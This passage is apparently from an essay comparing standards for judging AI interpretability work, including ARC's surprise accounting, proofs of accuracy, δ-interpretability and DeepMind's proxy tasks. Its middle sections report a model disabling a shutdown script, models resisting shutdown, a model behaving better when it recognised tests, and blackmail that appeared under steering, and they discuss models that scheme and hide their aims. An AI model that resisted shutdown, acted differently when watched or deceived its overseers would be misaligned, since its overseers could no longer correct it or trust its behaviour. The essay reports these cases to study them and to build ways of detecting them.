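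ARC's intuition is that deduction can match sampling on every network because any large enough departure from the expected result must have a cause that someone could point out. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should apparently output 1 half the time but does so only 49% of the time. Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can then describe the resulting correlations. Or the output may depend on only ten of the bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list the ten bits, and the estimator can check the combinations. If it has time to check half of them, it does slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that deduction can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

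An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle. In this version, another algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, and takes no longer than the training, up to a constant factor.

### Surprise accounting

A low squared error doesn't show that an explanation has captured everything there is to explain. For this, ARC uses surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) sums up as

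$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The surprise of the explanation and the surprise given the explanation are both measured in bits, where an event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The surprise of the explanation counts the things that just happened to work out, such as a weight having the right sign. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the model's behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation. An empty explanation leaves all of the surprise in place, whereas an empty hypothesis gets a perfect score in causal scrubbing.

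ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins them. The circuit outputs TRUE on all $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs. Without an explanation, each of these outputs is as surprising as a coin toss that comes up heads, so the total is 256 bits. Each pattern that someone notices adds bits to one term and may remove bits from the other:

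| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE for 3/4 of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

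Together, the patterns show that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half, and "A or not A" is always true. Noticing the NOT gates barely lowered the total, but it set up the final step.

ARC counts an explanation as giving full understanding when its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. Researchers can then stop looking for a better explanation. If only one in $2^{40}$ randomly drawn networks did as well as the trained one, for example, training would have applied 40 bits of optimisation. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then copied and negated it, so there was no further structure to find, barring a fluke. Under the same rule, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorises facts, unless another explanation has a lower total surprise.

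### Three small networks

AlgZoo is ARC's collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC published it in January 2026 as a test for anyone who hopes to understand models fully. ARC argues that the field has spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex models and too much on partly understanding enormously complex ones.

ARC analysed three networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest has ten weights and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it only has to find the smaller one. It reads them one at a time, using two neurons:

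$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hi}x_0),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_1+W^{hi}x_1),\qquad \text{scores}=W^{oh}h_2.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The three tables $W^{hi}$, $W^{hh}$ and $W^{oh}$ hold two, four and four weights. The network picks the position with the higher score. Let $\Delta$ be the score for $x_1$ minus the score for $x_0$. $\Delta$ should be positive exactly when $x_0 > x_1$.

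Because ReLU is linear except at zero, the plane of all pairs $(x_0, x_1)$ divides into regions, and in each of them

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1, \qquad a_0, a_1 > 0.$$

There are six regions. In the four away from the diagonal $x_0 = x_1$, the network is always right as long as the correct one of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger. In the two that contain the diagonal, the coefficients must be almost equal. In the trained network they agree to about 1 part in $2^{11}$.

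The error rate follows from geometry. In each of the two diagonal regions, the line on which the network switches its answer is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{-11}$ radians away from the true diagonal. The inputs come from a normal distribution, so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the share of inputs that fall between the two lines is

$$\frac{2\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2^{-11}}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi\times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

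This estimate is very close to the measured error rate. Calculating it took a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

ARC's count of the surprise is as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions away from the diagonal.
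- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the two diagonal regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits, because almost no surprise remains once the explanation is known. ARC says this plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, since training probably had to push the coefficients close together. ARC is "relatively comfortable" calling this full understanding. The comparison with training is the weakest step, because ARC argued for the match but did not measure it. The count also involves some choice, since one could argue that one of the sign checks should not count and the total is 39, because swapping the two neurons leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

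The analysis also shows how to build a better network by hand. If all ten weights are 1 or −1 with the right signs, the scores become $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$, and the network never makes a mistake.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking its regions one by one would add too much surprise, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The estimate roughly matches sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, though it is less sure. A hand-built version reaches 99.99% accuracy.

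The third model has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has not managed to explain it. Checking it region by region is infeasible because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation, so the researchers looked for features instead. One neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another stores how far the latest exceeds it. Three more neurons compute similar quantities, including the maximum with one particular earlier number left out. Such leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. A hand-built network with 22 neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima is right 99% of the time.

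However, this accounts for only five of the 16 neurons. Most of the others have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one. Small approximation errors also build up in the more complex neurons. By ARC's standard, the five-neuron explanation is not yet adequate because it doesn't lead to a good estimate of the network's accuracy, though researchers who study circuits might consider it a partial success.

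ARC has posed an open challenge to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy mechanistically and matches the squared error of random sampling using the same amount of computation. ARC suggests testing the method on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, so that one lucky guess doesn't count. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough, and full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting would be harder still.

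### Wide networks with random weights

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Both the weights and the inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate a network's average output over these inputs, given its weights.

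In the first layer, this is easy to do without running the network. Each neuron there receives a weighted sum of normally distributed numbers, which is also normally distributed. If the sum has standard deviation $\sigma$, its average after the ReLU is exactly $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. In later layers, the incoming numbers are correlated and not exactly normal, so the method has to track how they differ from a normal distribution.

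It does this with cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution is from normal. Cumulant propagation works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, for which every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Pass the cumulants through a table of weights, which needs only an exact formula.
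3. Pass them through the ReLU, using a polynomial series to approximate it and dropping cumulants above some order $K$.
4. Repeat for each layer and read off the mean at the output.

The error in step 3 shrinks as the network gets wider, but only if the method treats a neuron's relation to itself more precisely than its relation to other neurons. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

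They prove two results for networks of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The basic method reaches an average squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the running time of sampling up to a constant factor. When the target $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, a faster version takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, making it faster than sampling by a factor of about $n$.

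The experiments used ReLU networks and compared the methods at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. At a width of 256, the best versions had around 1,000 times lower squared error than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, they were less accurate than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The advantage was greatest for rare events. With about the same amount of computation as 5,695 sampled runs, the method estimated probabilities of roughly 1 in 570,000 with an error under 30%, whereas sampling does worse than guessing zero for events this rare. Counting operations somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because minor operations take up most of the running time in the current code.

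The result shows that deduction can beat sampling on a problem where sampling is the standard method. But a random network has no learned behaviour to explain, so the result gives little evidence about whether deduction can account for what a network learns in training. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees cover only random weights, not trained ones.

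ARC has also made the problem a public contest, hosted by AIcrowd with $100,000 in prizes. Contestants estimate the average outputs of random networks with eight hidden layers on a fixed budget of operations, and may use any method, including sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), a write-up from the first phase, reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. The entry runs the network on a fixed set of input points, which the contestant chose for their mathematical properties without looking at the network. This is numerical integration, and it explains nothing about any particular network. A good score on squared error for a given amount of computation therefore doesn't show understanding unless someone also checks that the method was mechanistic.

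### Proofs of accuracy

A proof needs no such check, because it is either valid or invalid. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of $K$ numbers and then proved statements of the form "this model's accuracy is at least $b$". They scored each proof by its length and how close the bound $b$ came to the true accuracy.

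A proof should be judged on both its length and the tightness of its bound. Checking every input gives the tightest possible bound, but with 100 possible numbers and $K = 4$ the proof would have to cover 100 million inputs. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes almost no work, but the bound is useless. Useful proofs lie between these extremes, and they are shorter than an exhaustive check because they rely on the model's structure. For example, a proof might show that the model attends more to larger numbers, and then use that fact to treat many inputs together.

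Gross and colleagues devised 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested how well the proofs transferred across 151 training runs and four values of $K$. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds. This supports using proof length and tightness to measure the quality of an explanation. However, the evidence comes from one simple task, and the link between proof length and understanding depends on how the researchers measured understanding.

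They also found a serious obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. In any real network, parts that are irrelevant to the task still interact slightly. An informal explanation can ignore these interactions, but a proof must allow for the worst case of each one, and the allowances add up. ARC, which supported the work, concluded from this that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof must in effect show that no hidden structure ruins the result, and proving a lack of structure is very hard. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of $\pi$, for instance, but nobody has proved it.

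ARC's alternative is to assume a lack of structure until someone points out otherwise. It called an estimate made this way a heuristic explanation, and later preferred the term "mechanistic estimate". Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote one for the largest-number model from the proofs project. He approximated the small interactions instead of bounding them, and his estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. Unlike a valid proof, though, an estimate can turn out to be wrong when someone finds more structure. In surprise accounting, the surprise of the explanation plays the role of a proof's length, and the remaining surprise plays the role of its tightness.

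### Certified debugging

Another way to keep proofs is to prove less, as certified debugging does. It aims for exact statements about a limited set of inputs, $D$, rather than statements about a model's average accuracy or everything it might ever do. This applies a standard from software engineering to language models. Engineers cannot prove that a web browser will never crash, but they can prove that one routine handles memory safely.

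The work has three stages. The engineer finds the mechanism responsible for a failure, and tests the finding by searching $D$ for counterexamples, such as an input where the model fails although the mechanism is inactive. The engineer then changes the mechanism. Finally, a program proves that the change removed the failure and altered nothing else. If $f$ is the old model, $f'$ the repaired one, and $F$ the inputs in $D$ on which $f$ fails, the certificate says that

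$$f'(x) \text{ is acceptable for every } x \in D, \quad\text{and}\quad f'(x) = f(x) \text{ for every } x \in D \setminus F.$$

This standard is stricter than the ablation tests on circuits, which report averages over sampled inputs, and it does not depend on a reader's judgement. If the explanation missed a second mechanism that causes the same failure, the proof would fail, and the search might find an input that shows why.

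However, the number of possible inputs grows quickly with prompt length. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, so a proof has to exploit structure even for prompts this short. Today's verification tools also cope badly with standard attention heads, and developers might have to redesign the heads. The certificate depends on a precise definition of "acceptable" too. This is easy enough to write for a routine in a browser, but defining a harmful or unfair answer brings back the problem of incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim described. Certified debugging therefore looks most promising for narrow, well-specified faults.

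### What counts as mechanistic

ARC's estimates avoid the worst-case bounds that weaken proofs, but they rely on the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk on ARC's work, suggests that the matching sampling principle could offer a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. ARC admits that the principle is not fully formal without a definition of "mechanistic", but says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work.

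This gap matters because random sampling already meets the other two requirements. It uses $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs and has exactly the error that the formula allows. The conjecture would be trivially true without the third requirement, so all of its content depends on the undefined word.

One ARC researcher, who writes that he doesn't speak for the whole organisation, suggests as a rule of thumb that a mechanistic method should never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. The rule covers a model's parts as well as its outputs, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the method may not assume that they are correlated in general. It may still pick at random which inputs to check, as long as it draws no conclusion about the rest.

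The rule is clear enough to sort most cases, and it would exclude the contest entry with the fixed input points, which treats those points as representative of all inputs. But a person has to apply the rule to decide which estimates qualify, even though ARC's scores can then rank those estimates without a human reader. The contest's organisers seem to accept this, since AIcrowd lists a separate $20,000 prize for the submission that does most for ARC's research agenda, and that award depends on the ideas in the write-up as well as the score.

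### Trained networks

Most of the interesting structure comes from training, for which ARC has a plan but no working method. Its first serious attempt was on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on this case but no complete solution, and acknowledged that the setting was fairly narrow.

ARC wants to record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights during training, because it may be impossible to recover that structure from the finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does. In the worst case, a trained network could be just as opaque. If ARC is right, outsiders who receive only a model's weights could not produce a robust explanation of it, because they would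 also need access to its training.

The same ARC researcher calls this part of the agenda "half-baked". ARC has no complete list of the kinds of structure that training can produce and no settled way to encode them for an estimator. He writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Real data poses a further difficulty. Wu and colleagues could write down the distribution of their inputs, but nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC proposes to learn about the inputs by sampling and about the model by deduction. It reasons that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the outside world to do so. ARC had spent little time on this problem when the researcher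 described it.

ARC's executive director is cautious about its chances in *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC is betting that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he puts at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. These are one person's guesses, and his position gives him reason to be optimistic, but few interpretability programmes have described so plainly what failure would look like.

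### Explanations nobody understands

In its post on the small networks, ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The approach clearly doesn't meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability. A doctor who wanted to know why a model rated patients with asthma as low-risk would learn nothing from a formal object that is as long as the model.

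This hardly matters for some purposes, such as guarding against the scheming that worries Gao. A developer with a trustworthy estimate of how often a model would misbehave could refuse to release it, or train it until the estimate fell, without knowing how the misbehaviour arises.

The developer would need a reason to trust the estimate, though, and could not get one by reading the explanation. The estimator would not check the explanation either. ARC doesn't require a check in the version of the principle where explanations are built during training, and it argues that the accuracy guarantee makes one unnecessary. But the guarantee covers only the average error over the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. That average can be small even if the estimate for one run is badly wrong, and a developer usually releases the model from a single run.

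## The view that success is usefulness on a task

An estimate of how often a model will misbehave matters because a developer can act on it. Some researchers extend this reasoning to all interpretability work. They judge an explanation by how much it helps achieve something else, such as a more accurate model, a safer release or a better diagnosis. They would count a partial explanation that leads to a repair as a success, but not a complete one that changes nothing.

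### δ-interpretability

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, turned this idea into a formula. They score a procedure, meaning any way of extracting and passing on information, by its effect on a learner they call the target model. The target can be a person, a linear model, a decision tree or another neural network. Let $e_M$ be the expected error of a model $M$ on the data of interest. A procedure is δ-interpretable for a target $M_T$ if the information it supplies turns $M_T$ into a model $M_T'$ of the same class, with

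$$e_{M_T'} \le \delta \cdot e_{M_T}.$$

Suppose a small decision tree misclassifies 20% of cases, and 15% after someone retrains it with information from a large neural network. The procedure then scores δ = 15/20 = 0.75. Another procedure that cut the error to 12% would score 0.6 and rank higher. δ is 1 if the error stays the same and above 1 if it rises.

The target model has to stay in the same class so that nobody can get a good score by switching to a bigger model. A linear model can learn which inputs to use and how much weight to give them, but it can't use a discovery about how two inputs interact, so that discovery doesn't improve the score. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the set-up to a parent who judges a teacher by testing the child before and after the lesson.

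In a longer version, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, calculated δ for a range of existing methods:

| Information supplied | Target | Error before | Error after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four rules about chip production | An engineer | 20% of wafers out of specification | 19% | 0.95 |
| 19 extra diagnosis variables | Linear model of health costs | 103.64% of average cost | 95.83% | 0.925 |
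| Well-chosen example images | Digit classifier that copies the label of the nearest example | 25.9% | 14.8% | 0.57 |
| An ordered list of rules linking symptoms to diseases | Students | 50% | 18% | 0.36 |
| An unordered set of such rules | Students | 50% | 3% | 0.06 |

The two student rows can be compared because the students did the same task. The other rows measure different kinds of error, and the engineer's δ of 0.95 may be worth more money than any other number in the table.

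Accuracy on ordinary data is often not enough, so Dhurandhar and colleagues added a second score, γ, for robustness. They measure each model's error on the usual test sample, $T$, and on a second sample, $R$, made of disturbed or unusual inputs. The gap between the two errors must shrink to at most γ times its former size:

$$\hat e^{R}_{M_T'} - \hat e^{T}_{M_T'} \;\le\; \gamma\,\big(\hat e^{R}_{M_T} - \hat e^{T}_{M_T}\big).$$

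If the decision tree's error on disturbed inputs was 30% before and 21% afterwards, the gap fell from 10 points to 6, and γ is 0.6. A good γ is easy to get on its own, since a model that is equally inaccurate on ordinary and disturbed inputs has no gap and scores 0. One method in the paper, defensive distillation, trains a network on the probabilities that another network of the same size assigns to each answer. It scored γ = 0.8 and δ = 1.27, so it made the network slightly more robust and less accurate. Dhurandhar and colleagues also enter γ = 0 where robustness was not tested. This follows from the formula, because both gaps are then zero, but it gives untested procedures the best possible score.

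The definition leaves out several things people want from an explanation. It doesn't require the information to be true of any model. In its general form, the procedure need not have access to a complex model, so collecting more data and retraining the target would satisfy the inequality. A narrower form requires the information to come from a complex model, but an inaccurate description of that model would still count if the target improved. The target also need not be understandable to anyone. Dhurandhar and colleagues also allow "error" to mean disagreement with what people already believe, in which case a low δ indicates plausibility instead of faithfulness.

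δ also depends heavily on the starting point. The 50% for the students is the score expected from guessing, not a measurement of how they did without the rules. The engineer used the rules to find a fault in the gas flows, and the calculation credits the rules with the whole gain, although he might have found the fault some other way. In the health-cost example, the procedure added inputs to the target, which by the usual mathematical measure changes its class. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that experts could still understand the enlarged model, so human judgement decides whether the condition holds.

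Finally, someone must already know which error to measure. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a neural network that detected malware mainly from missing or ungrammatical comments in the code. Giving this rule to a simple detector would lower its error on the existing data and produce a good δ. But a security engineer would see that malware with well-written comments would get through. Only γ could reflect this weakness, and only if someone had thought to include such programs in the second sample.

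### North stars and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team aimed at complete reverse engineering for several years before it came to judge its work by usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, gives the team's reasons. The team was disappointed with progress toward complete reverse engineering, including its own. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools. The newest models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and cheating on tasks. The team still regards reverse engineering as one bet among several, but thinks researchers should judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

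The strategy starts with a "north star", an intermediate goal towards making artificial general intelligence go well, such as stopping future models from acting differently when they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researcher picks a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards the north star. In this example, the task is to find a current model that behaves differently under test and suppress the difference. Success on a good proxy task would make the researcher believe that the north star was closer. The researcher then tries the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and builds something new only when they fail.

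Three cases did much to persuade the team. The first is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. A group led by Jack Lindsey used steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. They subtracted the activations on a prompt suggesting real use from those on a prompt suggesting a test, and used the difference as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

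This took one pair of prompts and very little understanding of the model. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called the method "incredibly stupid" and the work impactful. The 8% needs careful interpretation because the direction might also carry concepts related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it could then cause the misbehaviour it was meant to reveal. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but lists it as something to check. The team also reports that several other steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the result depends on which direction the researchers choose.

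The second case is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For the first half of 2024, the team tried to make the rewritten activations closer to the originals without using more features. The score improved, but nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered, or how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. Nanda doesn't think he learned much in those months. The team learned more when it tried to use the features. They were good at revealing things the researchers didn't expect, but did worse than simpler methods when the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

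In the third case, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems in a computer terminal. A message warned that the machine would shut down if the model asked for the next problem, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion, since the model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, as they would expect if their explanation was right. They did not need to look inside the network. The explanation may not hold for every model, because researchers at Palisade, another organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

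The team lets researchers explore without a task for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, after which they must find a way to test what they think they have learned. The test should not rely on interpretability's own concepts. For example, finding that steering a model with a direction built from test-related prompts makes it blackmail more often is stronger evidence than reporting that a feature is "causally meaningful" and seems to represent awareness of tests.

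δ looks too narrow for these cases. Steering made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse, so δ would be far above 1 if the target were the model itself. But the audit benefited Anthropic, which had wrongly estimated how its model would behave. Calculating δ for Anthropic would require knowing the true rate of misbehaviour in real use, and the audit was necessary because nobody knew that rate.

### Actionability

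Orgad and colleagues propose actionability as a similar standard for the whole field but don't tie it to artificial general intelligence. An insight has to lead to action outside interpretability research, and they define an action as a decision that a person would not have made without the insight. Improvements in safety and in performance both count. Some researchers accept only safety as a goal and see better performance as a potentially dangerous side effect.

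Under this definition, a repair the engineer was about to make anyway would not count in favor of the rules, as it would under δ, which compares only before and after. This definition is harder to apply, though, because it needs a control group or other evidence of what he would have done without the rules.

Orgad and colleagues measure actionability on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. Exact instructions are highly concrete, while a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is barely concrete. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. Research on the GPT-2 circuit for finishing sentences about Mary and John ranks low on both dimensions, although Orgad and colleagues value it as groundwork for others. Methods that edit a fact inside a language model, which built on findings about how the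 MLP layers store facts, rank high on both. Proposals for deciding when to trust a scientific model's predictions are often concrete but untested.

Their criteria for evaluating an insight depend on the kind of action it supports:

- If developers use the insight to change a model, the change should beat ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) on ordinary measures such as accuracy. Intervening on the parts that the explanation names should have the predicted effect and leave unrelated abilities intact. The finding should also carry over to other training runs, model sizes and designs.
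- If the people who use a model rely on the insight, the question is whether they do their own task better or faster, or know better when to trust the model. They must be able to understand the explanation, and it should not change much between repeated runs or after tiny changes to the input.
- If regulators use the insight, it should make some intervention feasible, such as a safety audit, or cheaper than a blunt measure such as halting deployment.

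The criteria for changing a model include faithfulness, which δ does not measure. Under these criteria, an improved number after an intervention is not enough to show success. The intervention must also have the predicted effect and affect only its target.

Orgad and colleagues think that the field rewards new methods more than demonstrated uses. As evidence, they cite a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. The figure is hard to interpret. Counting papers that only one reviewer flagged raises it, but people who submit to such a workshop have presumably thought about applications more than most, which lowers it.

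### Whether explanations help people decide

Researchers can test whether explanations help people who make decisions with a model, such as doctors and loan officers, by showing some participants the model's answer with an explanation and others the answer alone.

Experiments on whether explanations help people perform tasks with a machine have had mixed results. In some of those reviewed in *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations improved the joint performance of person and machine, occasionally beyond what either achieved alone, or made people less likely to follow the machine's mistakes. Other experiments found no effect. Orgad and colleagues cite Spillner and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that explanations do not reliably improve performance.

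A model can also show its user how confident it is, with almost no extra work. In one study covered by *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), people working with an AI system did better than the system alone, but explanations did not improve their performance significantly more than confidence scores did. In another, with 70 participants, those who received a lot of information did no better than those who received little. In a third, with 60 participants, meaningless explanations made it harder to tell how well the system was performing. Experiments of this size can easily miss a modest benefit, so they don't show that explanations are useless, but they do shift the burden of proof to anyone who recommends explanations as an aid to decisions.

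The student results in Dhurandhar and colleagues' table seem to contradict this, since rules cut the students' expected error from 50% to 3%. The difference is probably that the students had either the rules or nothing, and the rules more or less told them how to answer. A doctor who sees the model's diagnosis and confidence has most of the useful information before seeing an explanation. The explanation can then help mainly by showing when the model is wrong, which is difficult if it makes every answer look reasonable. The gap in ability between the person and the model also matters. *Explain To Decide* suggests that experimenters choose models whose performance is close to that of the participants, and if the model is far better, the best policy may be to accept its answers.

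Explanations may be more useful when a model has learned something that people haven't. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In a 2025 study described by Orgad and colleagues, Schut and colleagues interpreted AlphaZero's strategies and found new chess concepts that could be taught to grandmasters. Here the grandmaster is the target model in Dhurandhar and colleagues' sense. The grandmaster can use the concept without the machine, so the explanation doesn't have to be more useful than a confidence score. Few fields suit this approach as well as chess, because a program can test a new idea by playing it out.

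### Winning the task without understanding

The main objection to this view is that a researcher can succeed on a proxy task without understanding anything, and that success on the task may not advance the real goal. Google DeepMind's team raises the second problem itself, with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived strategically. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

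The team advises researchers to look for flaws in their own proxy regularly, test on different data, and replace the proxy when it stops tracking the north star. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly supports the strategy but argues that it gives researchers no way to tell when the proxy needs replacing, and calls this the central open problem in the framework. He is right that there is no general test. A direct check would require an experiment on the north star itself, and if that were possible nobody would need a proxy. Each new generation of models provides a partial check, because earlier proxy tasks stood in for work on future models. Researchers can see whether a method they chose on last year's model still works on this year's. If it fails, they learn something about the proxy, though perhaps too late to help with that model.

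Yogesh develops the first problem in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Researchers who work with a model's internals but count only the metric do the extra work of studying internals, then compete with simpler methods that skip it. Projects survive if they beat those methods, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. For example, researchers use one language model to put another model's activations into words. The descriptions may be useful for monitoring, but they can include thoughts that the activations do not contain. Yogesh concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

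Google DeepMind's reply is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such task, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. One weakness of this task is that the second group also received training documents, some of them obviously suspicious, so part of the work was a clever text search. A simpler proxy is any prediction that could turn out to be false, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user.

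How researchers arrive at a prediction affects how much its success proves. While using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up, two junior researchers supervised by the team found features that were active when a model recognised the person or thing it was being asked about. Changing these features made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or claim ignorance of easy facts. It is easy to build a steering direction that disrupts "I don't know" by searching for one directly, so doing that would have shown very little. The researchers found these features without looking for an effect on refusals, so the effect is real evidence that they had understood something.

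This reply answers the first problem well for tasks built around predictions, but less well for tasks where only the outcome counts, such as the steering of Sonnet 4.5. That hardly matters for Anthropic's immediate purpose, because an auditor who needs to know whether a test result is genuine can use a crude method that works, provided someone checks for side effects. The difficulty is greater for the scheming that worries Gao. Researchers can score a method on a model that misbehaves in ways they can recognise, but they have nothing to score against when a model successfully hides its aims. They would have to assume that a method that worked on the first kind of model also works on the second.

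## The view that understanding needs no fixed goal, and the view that it cannot be had

Researchers who judge an explanation by its usefulness must first decide what it should be useful for. Some scientists object that nobody can know this in advance, because discoveries often matter for reasons their discoverers did not foresee. Sceptics doubt that anyone can explain large models in a way people could understand, or that anyone needs to. Both groups oppose organising the field around a formal objective, but they agree on little else.

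### Curiosity without a task

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, compares interpretability to glassmaking in Venice around 1600. He wrote the essay after a workshop asked for his opinion of Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks. Venetian lenses already had an excellent practical use in spectacles. In 1609, Galileo ground Venetian glass into a telescope and showed the city's senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons around Jupiter. Anyone who judged the telescope by how early it revealed a ship would have had no reason to fund those observations.

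Bau thinks AI has put researchers in a similar position. It gives them an example of intelligence other than the human mind, and they can take this one apart. He wants them to use it to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no application. But he doesn't want the whole field to work this way. He also values research on detecting deception, and he thinks it matters most to teach people what AI systems have learned, as in the work on AlphaZero's chess concepts.

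The Galileo story is limited evidence because Bau chose it knowing how it ended, and we rarely hear about curious people who found nothing. One reader also objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long worked on the deepest scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed, revised the essay, and replied that some questions are more important than others. Galileo had no score to improve, but his observations could favour one of two rival theories, which put either the Earth or the Sun at the centre. Research without a fixed goal can still be rigorous if it has a question that observations can help answer.

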